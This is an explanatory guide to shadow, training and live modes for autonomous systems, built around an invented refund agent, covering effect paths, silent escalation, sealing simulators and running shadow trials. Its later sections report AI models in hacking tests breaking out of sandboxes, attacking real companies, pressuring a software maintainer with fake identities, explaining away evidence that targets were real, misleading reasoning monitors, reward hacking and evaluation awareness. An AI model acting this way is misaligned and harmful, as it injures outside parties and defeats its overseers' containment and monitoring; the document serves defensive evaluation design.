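# Shadow, Training and Live Modes for Autonomous Systems: What Each Permits and How to Control the Switch

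## What shadow, training and live modes are

Shadow mode, training mode and live mode are three ways of running an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that chooses actions without a person directing each one. In training mode, the system acts inside a simulation. In shadow mode, it receives real inputs and proposes actions, which are logged but not carried out. In live mode, it receives real inputs and its actions take effect in the world, within limits enforced from outside the system. A fourth mode is stopped mode, in which the system neither proposes actions nor takes them. Its operators must always be able to return it to this mode. A mode switch is a change from one mode to another. It is upward if it gives the system more power to act on the world and downward if it gives less.

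A system in training mode need not learn anything, although "training" in machine learning means adjusting a model on data. For example, engineers who test a finished system on rare cases in a simulator are also running it in training mode.

In an invented example, a shop uses a software agent to decide 400 refund requests a day. In live mode the agent may pay at most 200 euros per refund and 5,000 euros per day. These limits are invariants, conditions that must hold in every state the system can reach. The payment system enforces them, so they hold even if the agent misbehaves. Twenty-five refunds of 200 euros reach the daily limit. To get through all 400 requests within that limit, the agent has to keep the average payout, counting refusals as zero, at or below 12.50 euros.

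### Two questions

You can tell which mode a system is in by whether its inputs are real and whether its outputs can change the world. These two factors give four combinations.

| Inputs | Effect of outputs | Mode | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | Shadow | Reads today's requests; a log keeps its proposals while staff decide |
| Simulated | Simulated | Training | Decides invented requests; a mock payment system books the refunds |
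| Real | Real | Live | Decides today's requests and pays customers, within the limits |
| Simulated | Real | None; this is an accident | Decides invented requests, and real money leaves the account |

The question about outputs is whether they can change the world, regardless of what anyone intends. An effect path is any route by which an output can do so, such as a credential, a network connection or a motor. The refund agent's obvious effect path is its credential for the payment system, but an email account from which it can write to customers and permission to edit the order database are effect paths too. If any of these is open, the agent is not in shadow mode, even if its settings page labels it "shadow".

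Real inputs are those that arrive from the operation as it runs. A replay of last year's refund requests therefore belongs to training mode, even though real customers wrote them. *Shadow Deployment*, a manual page for ezrules, software that applies decision rules to incoming events, similarly distinguishes backtesting, which runs on stored events, from shadow deployment, which runs on traffic as it arrives.

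That distinction matters because results on stored data can overstate how well a system will perform in use. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney behind a blockage, in infants. Its earlier AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two groups, was 0.90. When the researchers ran it on incoming patients and hid its predictions from the clinicians, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The incoming patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the model reached between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of incoming patients. The earlier score did not predict the drop, though one model is not enough to establish how often such drops happen.

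Nobody should choose to combine simulated inputs with real effects. People fill simulations with invented customers, absurd sums and deliberate faults because they have no real effects there, but in this combination they would change real accounts. An engineer may feed invented sensor readings to a real motor on a test bench, but the bench is then part of the simulation because nothing beyond it moves. The dangerous combination happens by accident, typically when a test environment shares a credential or a network connection with the real one. AI agents under evaluation did reach real systems in 2026.

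### What each mode permits

| | Training | Shadow | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading real data | Only stored copies | Yes, without the power to alter it | Yes |
| Acting | Only on the simulation | No | Yes, within the invariants |
| Learning from results | Yes, from results that the simulation computes | In part: people can compare proposals with what staff decided | Yes, from real results, though a system that changes in use drifts away from the evidence that justified going live |
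| Deliberately causing failures | Yes | Only in the system's own copy of the inputs | No, short of a planned drill |
| Running unattended | Yes, if the simulation is sealed off | Yes, but someone has to read the log | Only within the limits, with someone able to stop it |

As the row on failures shows, shadow mode cannot replace training mode. Ordinary traffic may go months without a payment service failing in the middle of a refund, while a simulation can produce that failure every minute. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a design for upgrading the components of AI systems such as robots, uses both modes. In its sandbox, developers corrupt what the new component observes, disturb its timing, make its tools fail and stress-test its permissions. In its shadow runs, the old and new versions receive the same live input, but only the old one controls the task.

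A simulation contains only what its builders thought of. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes a read-only shadow mode for a factory-scheduling agent, in which the agent sees the live state of the plant while its consequential actions stay in simulation. According to the paper, real operation can expose conditions such as temporary maintenance, shift changes, human overrides and late insertions into the production plan. When the agent and the plant disagree, the model of the plant may be wrong, and the paper warns against blaming the agent for every mismatch.

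Shadow mode is weakest for learning, because it is designed to stop the system's decisions from having effects. Suppose the refund agent proposes to refuse a claim and a member of staff pays it. The log records the disagreement, but nobody will find out whether the customer would have accepted the refusal, complained or left. Medicine has the same difficulty. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a silent deployment can assess diagnostic performance on incoming cases, speed, technical reliability and likely failure modes, but it cannot directly establish that the software reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time.

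### Between shadow and live

Two further modes lie between shadow and live. In advisory mode, people see the system's proposals and decide for themselves what to do. In approval mode, the system carries out an action only after a person approves it.

Shadow mode differs from advisory mode in whether the person deciding a case sees the system's proposal first. An evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid the outputs from radiologists and clinicians, partly to rule out automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. If the refund agent's proposal appears on a clerk's screen beside the customer's letter, the clerk becomes an effect path, because the agent is influencing refunds through the clerk even though it cannot pay one itself.

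Approval mode gives the agent access to the payment system, which it doesn't need in advisory mode because the clerk enters the refund. The clerk must click to approve a refund before the agent can issue it. A bug that skips this approval step turns approval mode into live mode, whereas the same bug in advisory mode couldn't issue a refund because the agent would have no access to the payment system.

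### Levels of autonomy and partial rollouts

A mode is different from a level of autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy, which are much older than AI agents, to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines remotely. It cites SAE J3016, the levels of driving automation, as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and distinguish it from agency, which depends on the means the agent has to act. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision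 has high autonomy and low agency.

A mode is closer to agency in this sense. The refund agent in shadow mode may work through all 400 requests with nobody involved, which puts it at the top of a scale of autonomy, but it still cannot move any money. A low level of autonomy does not guarantee a safe mode either. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a six-step setting that runs from "explain only" to scheduled work in the user's absence. The setting changes how the agent interacts with its owner but not its permissions, which are enforced from outside. This separation is sensible, but it makes "explain only" a policy, so an agent on that setting still has an open effect path if its payment credential works.

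A partial rollout is live mode for a share of the cases, which makes it different from shadow mode. In ezrules, a candidate rule in shadow deployment returns nothing to the caller, and a user who wants it to affect some live traffic has to use a separate rollout feature. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020), a practitioner's blog post, makes the same distinction. A system in shadow mode does all its work, logs its decisions and then returns a default value as if it were switched off.

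Suppose the shop goes live with 5 per cent of requests, or twenty a day. Twenty refunds at the 200-euro limit come to 4,000 euros, four fifths of the most the agent could pay out in a day at full scale. Handling a small share of cases limits how many customers a bad agent reaches, but the shop would also need a lower daily limit to reduce the maximum daily payout much further. The other 380 requests can meanwhile run in shadow. One agent may therefore be in two modes at once, so the shop has to be able to tell which mode applies to each kind of decision and each effect path.

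### The names are not standard

The names shadow, training and live are a working convention, and usage varies by industry. In software, Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* gives "shadow deployment" and "shadowing traffic" as other names for shadow testing and notes its similarity to "dark launching". Medical writers use "silent trial" or "silent evaluation". *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* uses "silent evaluation" and "shadow mode" for the same stage and adds that no output may enter the medical record.

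These terms are synonyms, which is less of a problem than one term covering different things. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work that people and agents share, names its modes shadow, trial and production. Its shadow mode matches the definition above, and its trial mode, in which a person reviews every result, is roughly approval mode. Production, however, leaves the amount of review to local policy, so it covers anything from frequent approval to none.

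GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for automated workflows on the software-hosting platform, sets out four successive steps: report-only, staged, shadow evaluation and production writes. The workflow only previews proposed changes in the staged step, but in shadow evaluation it writes them to a target outside production. The extra step is useful because an agent that has only proposed refunds has never run the code that pays them. But a team that takes GitHub's "shadow" to mean that nothing gets written will leave a write path open.

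"Shadow" can also describe the checker instead of the agent. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a layer that permits, defers or denies each action an agent proposes. In shadow mode, the layer records its verdicts without enforcing them, which, taken at face value, means that denied actions still go ahead. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a sensible use of shadow mode for a monitor, which ran that way before its developers let it enforce anything. On its first production run, the monitor raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately repeated. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the next 26 days passed without an alarm. The agent being monitored was in production throughout, so anyone told that a system "is running in shadow" should ask which part of it is.

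The nearest candidate for a standard vocabulary is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification that defines 31 terms of its own but not shadow mode, training mode or live mode. Its general terms are still useful. A mode is a system state, defined as "one of several stages or phases of system operation". A controller is an authorised human or other external agent that performs a control, and a control point is the part of the interface where controls can be applied. Under the specification, an AI system does not control itself, which fits the rule that something outside the system enforces the invariants.

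ISO/IEC recommends that each state be meaningful to the business, last long enough for tests, be observable by qualified people and have a defined way to enter it. It is reasonable to ask the same of a mode. The specification also classes uncertain states as unsafe. By that definition, a refund agent is in an unsafe state if its operators cannot tell whether it is in shadow or live mode, even if it has not yet paid any refunds.

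### Silent escalation

Silent escalation occurs when a system gains more power to act on the world without an authorised, recorded and visible mode switch. It can happen in three ways, and it doesn't require ill will from anyone or unusual ability in the system.

One mistake is to start the refund agent in shadow mode but leave it the payment credential from an earlier trial, relying on an instruction not to pay. The agent can then issue real refunds from the first day, and its log of "proposals" may include refunds that customers have already received.

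Another case is a switch that only partly takes effect. The shop moves the agent from live mode back to shadow after a run of bad decisions. The agent runs on two servers, and the change doesn't reach one of them, so half the requests still produce payments while the dashboard shows shadow mode. Somebody authorised this switch, but the system ended up with more power than they had authorised.

An agent can also gain authority through habit. In approval mode, a single clerk who handles 400 refund requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the agent is nearly always right, the clerk will probably start approving requests without reading them, and the agent will then be deciding the refunds. Inspecting credentials and settings can uncover an open boundary or a failed switch, but it would miss this change because every payment still has a human approval.

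## Training in simulation and sealing it off from the real world

An autonomous system starts in training mode because mistakes do the least harm there. The shop can reset its refund simulator after every run, so it can test two versions of the agent on the same 400 requests with the same stock and account balance. If the results differ, the cause is either the change to the agent or chance, and repeated runs will show which. The shop can't make this comparison with real customers, because a customer who has already received a refund won't make the same request again under the same conditions.

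A reset can also go back to the middle of a run. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cut off the records of several agent runs at a chosen action, changed what the model had just read, and let it continue from there many times. The company did this to test which information would have changed the outcome.

By making the mock payment system fail just before it confirms a refund, the shop can find out whether the agent pays twice.

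Simulation also lets an agent carry a harmful plan through to the end without a victim. Shadow mode shows only the start of such a plan because the agent's actions aren't carried out. For example, a fraudster who is never paid won't reply with a larger claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test that needed a simulator for this reason. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated, then tested it in scenarios where a second language model made up the result of every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated enclosure, attacked simulated companies and tampered with the code that scored it. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity scenarios on several of its public models, and none went as far.

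### What a simulator gets wrong

The situations a simulator leaves out can matter a great deal. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds. Its models encountered such conditions by accident and attacked real companies.

The simulator can also differ from reality in much more ordinary ways. Suppose the shop's simulated customers accept the first refusal, while real ones write again, telephone or dispute the charge with their bank. An agent trained on the simulated customers will refuse too often. To look for such errors, the shop can run last month's requests and staff decisions through the simulator and compare the resulting complaints and repeat requests with those staff actually received. A close match suggests that the simulator responds realistically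 to the decisions staff made, but it is weaker evidence about decisions that only the agent would make.

A system that trains in a simulator can learn the simulator's mistakes. If a mock payment system counts every closed request as a success, it rewards an agent for closing requests without paying them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Two months earlier it had discarded three days of training on one model. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, because some of its training exercises had included one.

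Some systems also behave differently when they suspect a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness or test awareness. A fixed set of refund rules can't do this, but an agent built on a language model might recognize a test if every customer has the surname Test and every order number ends in three zeros. An agent that is more careful under observation will look safer than it is. Another agent may conclude that nobody can get hurt and do things in the simulator that it would not do to real people. It could then cause real harm if it is deployed and still treats the real world as a simulation.

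### Google's copy of the web

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a simulator designed to be both isolated and convincing. Google built it to test auto browse, a Chrome feature that carries out tasks on websites. The real web changes too often for engineers to repeat a test exactly, and an agent acting on real sites can do damage. The simulator contains thousands of simulated websites, and every run starts from the same clean state.

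The engineers first had to deal with web addresses. A user might ask the agent to download a podcast episode from "my youtube account", leaving the agent to work out where to go. If all the copied sites sat under one test domain, their addresses would reveal that it was a test. Google tried telling the agent to visit such an address, but this easily made it suspect a test. The engineers therefore let the agent request the real address. Its browser runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which intercepts the request before it reaches the public internet. The sandbox passes the request to a local proxy, a program between the browser and the sites, which returns the copy.

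Chrome normally blocks this kind of interception because criminals use it to impersonate websites. A genuine site proves its identity with a certificate that traces back to an authority the browser trusts. Google's proxy creates a certificate for each copied site on demand and signs it under Google's own authority. Engineers install that authority in the test browser beforehand, so the browser loads the copy without a warning. Google can do this because it controls the whole sandbox. An attacker elsewhere on the network would need administrator access to a user's computer to add a trusted authority to it.

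The copies also have to work, since an agent often notices when a site seems unfinished. A person describes what a user should be able to do on the site, and a team of AI agents builds it. A research agent writes the specification, which for an online shop might include product filters, a basket that keeps its contents, coupon codes and a multi-step checkout. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then click through the site in a browser, study screenshots and report faults. They check again after each repair, because it can introduce new faults.

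Because Google controls every page, its engineers can also test the agent's safeguards against indirect prompt injection. They plant hidden instructions in a page's text, images or screen-reader labels, at any step of a task. Planting the same instructions on a public site would expose other people's agents to them.

In this design the proxy both keeps traffic inside and makes the copy look real, which creates a risk that a cruder simulator doesn't have. If the proxy fails, an agent using a bank's real address could reach the bank, while an agent using an invented address would get an error message. A team that copies the design should make sure the sandbox has no other way out, and test this by switching off the proxy and checking that every request fails.

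Making a simulation look real also has limits. An agent that can inspect certificates might notice a certificate authority it doesn't know. It might also draw the wrong conclusion, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took genuine authorities it didn't recognise as signs of a simulation.

### The Anthropic incidents

Mythos 5 made that mistake during a test that should have had no connection to the internet. Anthropic first reported it on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic examined 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs.

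All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the environments, had left the connection open without either company knowing. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that block hacking in its public models, as developers usually do when measuring what a model can do.

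In September the company added a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

| Model | Runs | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet analysed this run in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of its production data | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
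| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 outside systems, which ran its malicious software, and a security company's live database | Called the environment a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Systems of outside organisations with no link to the exercise | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

The first review missed the Opus 4.6 run, which took place in January 2026, because the AI agent searching the records overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and has since agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude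 then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Seven runs out of 481 million transcripts is not a failure rate, because most of those transcripts came from settings where nothing like this could have happened. The search does make it less likely that a fifth case of the same kind remains hidden, but how much less depends on how reliably Claude reads transcripts. Anthropic reports a reason for caution, which is that a new set of monitors that read models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident in testing because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The larger search did find that incident, so it doesn't have quite the same weakness, but METR's investigation will be a better check than another search by Anthropic.

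Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular intervened, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had noticed anything.

### Set-up or model?

Anthropic's explanation changed over six weeks. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The harness is the software around a model, and alignment is how closely a model behaves as its developers intend. The company argued that it had told the models they were offline, which gave them some reason to treat real systems as simulated. It also pointed out that the newest of the three models had stopped once it identified its target as real.

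By 31 August Anthropic was blaming the models as well as the set-up. The September assessment named two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even if this could cause harm. The company also conceded that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote.

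The evidence for bias comes from showing the same material to the same model in a different setting. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, and they judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled a result as real only three times, about 1 per cent of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, while the original model was busy with a task and hadn't been asked. But it shows that the model could have recognised the signs that the systems were real.

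The edited replays provide better evidence of recklessness. Anthropic inserted signs that the internet was real just before the point where Mythos 5 settled on its plan to publish the malicious software. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside its sandbox in around 45 per cent, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated route instead in 22 per cent of replays.

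Replays also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If each stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the decisions depend on one another, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

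Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It identified the company as real but almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often.

These experiments have weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Other language models graded most of the answers, small changes in wording altered the responses, and many replays began from records that already contained harmful actions. Anthropic also tried to read the models' internal states but found only weak evidence that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements.

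The revised account is more convincing than the July one, but it does not excuse the set-up. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But isolation alone would not correct the models' faults. A system that explains away evidence to finish a task may do the same in live mode, where its connections are supposed to be open.

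### The UK case, where the connection was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident without any mistake about the network. According to its *Incident Report*, testers deliberately gave the agents internet access so that the agents could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it too. The testers had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. These agents were not in training mode by the definitions used here, because although the network they had to attack was simulated, they also had an open effect path to everyone on the internet.

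The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, it found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Some of the actions had limited effects outside the test, but the institute found no evidence of real harm.

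The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself, but the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff shut down every run within an hour.

The institute identified several causes. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope. That fault can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. The institute also admitted that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

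In October the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the models' behaviour. The institute's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results. Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

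One result seems to conflict with Anthropic's September experiments, in which a flat statement that the system was real stopped Mythos 5 from taking its original route. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the institute gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before. The position of the statement may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic put it in the result the model had just received and the institute put it in a summary of earlier work. The scenarios also differed, so this is only a guess. Either way, telling a model the truth about its surroundings is not a dependable safeguard.

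Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing an attack in a simulator because the model had written that nobody was real. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their advice is supported by the case of Mythos 5, which wrote that nobody was real while it was attacking real systems.

Good results are harder to interpret. In a simulated copy of its July incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They may have improved, or they may behave differently when they recognise a simulation, and another simulation of the same kind would not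 show which. Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world.

### Sealing the simulator

Nobody can yet predict from a simulation how such a model will behave outside it, so the simulator has to contain whatever the model does. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) requires this of test environments in general. The most detailed procedure is in the practices Anthropic set out in August for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic wrote them for hacking tests, but the refund agent needs the same five steps.

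| Step | In the refund simulator | Failure it would have caught or made less likely |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connection by default | The agent can reach its own language model and the mock payment system, and nothing else | All four Anthropic incidents and the UK agents' actions against outsiders |
| Verification beforehand | From the agent's machine, someone tries to reach the real payment system and fails | The open connection that Anthropic and Irregular had both overlooked |
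| A solvable task | Someone confirms that the order database is running and that each test request has a permitted answer | The research model's search for new targets after its own went offline; the UK runs with faulty prompts |
| Scope stated as an instruction | The prompt lists the systems the agent may use and forbids all others | Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet; the missing prohibition in the UK test |
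| Monitoring that can end the run | Any request to another system stops the run and alerts a person | Anthropic's runs of 10 to 34 hours; the UK activity that lasted from 25 to 28 July |

Cutting the network connection is the most effective safeguard because it works whatever the agent believes or intends. Anthropic allows one exception, a link to the model being tested, and wants the keys for that link kept outside the sandbox. The shop should likewise keep payment credentials out of its simulator. If the simulator holds a real credential, a single network fault could let it send real money to invented customers. For tests that need internet access, Anthropic will first work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. The UK institute now requires its staff to justify internet access each time, and is building finer controls over what an agent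 can reach.

Reading the configuration is not enough to verify the seal, since two companies wrongly believed theirs was closed. Anthropic asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. It should also run for a long time, because an evaluation of several thousand runs will probably expose a weakness that only one run in a thousand would find. Testing for escape also offers some protection against unknown flaws, like the one OpenAI's models exploited, which a simple connection check would miss.

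Outside suppliers need the same check. Kumari reports that an error by a third party gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during a test in July, and that the model altered a real website's database. Meta now requires independent verification that test environments are isolated, and it bans references to real companies in its scenarios. The ban would have helped in the Opus 4.7 incident, where the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website.

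An agent given an impossible task has a reason to look outside the simulation for a way to complete it. The research model lost its target because the machine had been set to run for only 24 hours. In another hacking test, which a configuration error had made unsolvable, UK AISI found a model running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. Giving the agent a way to end the task can help. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. The refund agent should likewise be able to return a request as undecidable.

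Developers still need some impossible tasks to find out whether an agent gives up properly. Anthropic has added one to its pre-release tests. Such a task needs the tightest seal, because developers already know the agent can't succeed by permitted means.

The scope is better worded as an instruction than as a claim about the environment. If somebody leaves a connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false and the agent has to decide what else might be untrue, whereas "You should not access the internet" still applies. But an instruction alone does not reliably keep an agent within scope. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, and in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. In a ten-hour run, far more than three turns will come after an instruction given at the start.

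A monitor needs information about the scope of the exercise and the power to block an action before it takes effect. It should watch network traffic as well as the agent's reasoning, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitors that relied on it. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But the company built them after those incidents, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch failures nobody has seen yet.

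### Leaks into live operations

Data can also leak out of a simulation into real systems. If the shop's simulated requests enter the queue that staff work from, a clerk may pay a customer who doesn't exist. If a simulated wave of fraud appears on the live dashboard, a manager may suspend refunds for everyone. Cutting the agent's internet connection won't prevent this, because the data can travel through an internal database or a shared screen. The shop should mark every simulated record and have its live systems reject any record with that mark. It should also give the simulator its own dashboard, so that staff don't mistake simulated numbers for real ones.

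## Running a shadow mode that can only propose

Shadow mode can show how the refund agent would handle the real requests that arrive tomorrow, which a simulator can't do because its builders invented the customers. But using real requests also makes containment harder. The shop can block all data from entering or leaving a simulator, but it has to keep feeding real data into a shadow system without letting anything out.

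### The procedure

The shop first sends the agent a copy of each request when staff receive it, along with the order history as of that moment. If the agent instead read the order record an hour later, the clerk might already have paid the refund, and the record would show it. The agent could then match the clerk's decision by reading it from the record, which would inflate its score.

The second step is to remove every effect path, starting with the payment credential. Someone then tries each path from the agent's machine to confirm that it no longer works.

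Third, the shop records each proposal with the inputs the agent read, the time, and the version of everything that shaped the answer. For an agent built on a language model, that includes the model, the prompt, the refund policy and the list of tools. Changing one sentence of the prompt makes a new version, and the shop shouldn't pool the new version's results with the old ones by default. GitHub advises teams to save predictions at the moment of decision rather than reconstruct them from logs afterwards. This is especially important for language models, which may answer the same request differently the second time.

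The silent trial of the hydronephrosis model shows why the record should include the inputs. From the scores alone, the researchers would have known that the model failed on incoming patients, but not that they could fix it by correcting for changes in the patients and images.

Fourth, the shop compares each proposal with the final staff decision, since a clerk may refuse a claim on Monday and pay it on Thursday after a complaint. It also has to know who or what made the decision. GitHub recommends recording whether a later correction came from a person or an automated process, and whether that source is trustworthy. If an existing rule pays every claim below 10 euros, an agent that agrees on those claims has only reproduced the rule. The shop should also define a match beforehand, so that nobody decides whether 38 euros agrees with 40 after seeing which answer favors the agent.

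Finally, people judge the disagreements, because the mistake may be the clerk's rather than the agent's. The reviewer should see the request and both decisions without knowing which came from the agent, and should be able to answer that both are acceptable or that the file doesn't contain enough information to decide. Reviewers also need some cases in which the agent and the clerk agreed, because both can be wrong in the same way. If they agree on 368 of the day's 400 requests, reviewing the 32 disagreements and 20 of the agreements at five minutes each takes four hours and twenty minutes. A shop that doesn't have time for this should review a random sample, whose size depends on what it wants to prove, rather than pick the cases that look interesting.

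The practitioner's post *Shadow mode deployments* describes a team that tested text classifiers in much this way. The classifiers sorted customers' messages so that another system could send automated answers. The team had trained them on old conversations with unreliable labels and didn't know how they would do on new ones. It ran them on current conversations, withheld the answers and had people evaluate a sample of the decisions. Within days it had figures for precision (the share of the classifiers' positive decisions that were correct) and recall (the share of true cases that they found). Estimating recall requires reviewers to check some of the cases the classifiers passed over as well.

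### Effect paths that are easy to miss

Few people will forget the payment credential. The paths that stay open are more likely to be things that nobody thinks of as actions.

| Path | What could happen at the shop | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| A read that writes | The agent opens a customer's message, the mailbox marks it as read, and the clerk skips it | Give the agent a copy of the message and no access to the mailbox |
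| A shared queue | The agent takes a request off the queue, and no clerk ever sees it | Feed the agent from a duplicate queue |
| A shared rate limit | The agent's parcel lookups use up the hourly allowance, and the clerks' lookups fail | Give the agent its own allowance, or stored copies of the results |
| A message to an outsider | The agent asks the customer for a photo, or asks the carrier to trace a parcel | Block outgoing messages and log them as proposals |
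| A program that reads the log | A nightly job pays every record marked "approved", including the agent's | Keep proposals where no other program looks for work |
| Staff who see the proposals | A clerk reads the agent's answer before deciding | Restrict the log to reviewers who don't decide refunds |

The last row is harder to enforce than it looks because the best reviewers of refund decisions are experienced clerks, and a clerk who reviews the agent's proposals in the morning may decide cases differently in the afternoon. If the shop has no other reviewer, it can at least delay the review until the clerk has finished that week's cases, though the clerk may still be influenced by the agent's habits the next week.

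Withholding the agent's findings will sometimes seem wrong. Suppose the agent notices that thirty customers have sent the same photograph of a broken vase. Telling the staff would save money, but it would also open an effect path and spoil the comparison. The problem is more serious in hospitals, when a hidden prediction points to a disease that clinicians have missed. Before the trial, the operators should decide which findings justify disclosure and who may disclose them. They should record each case in which this happens and exclude it from the comparison.

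No list of the ways the agent can affect the shop's work is complete, but the shop can check for ones it has missed by switching the agent off on randomly chosen days. If lookups are slower or clerks pay different amounts on the days when it runs, by more than chance would explain, the agent is affecting the work. This test will catch a steady influence but will probably miss a single email to one customer, so the shop should also search its outgoing mail and payment records for anything that came from the agent's machine.

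### Why an instruction not to act isn't enough

Leaving all the agent's tools in place and telling it not to use them is quicker than removing them, but it can go wrong, as several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) show. After the July incidents, in which models attacked real companies through a connection that should have been closed, the company widened its search to tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access.

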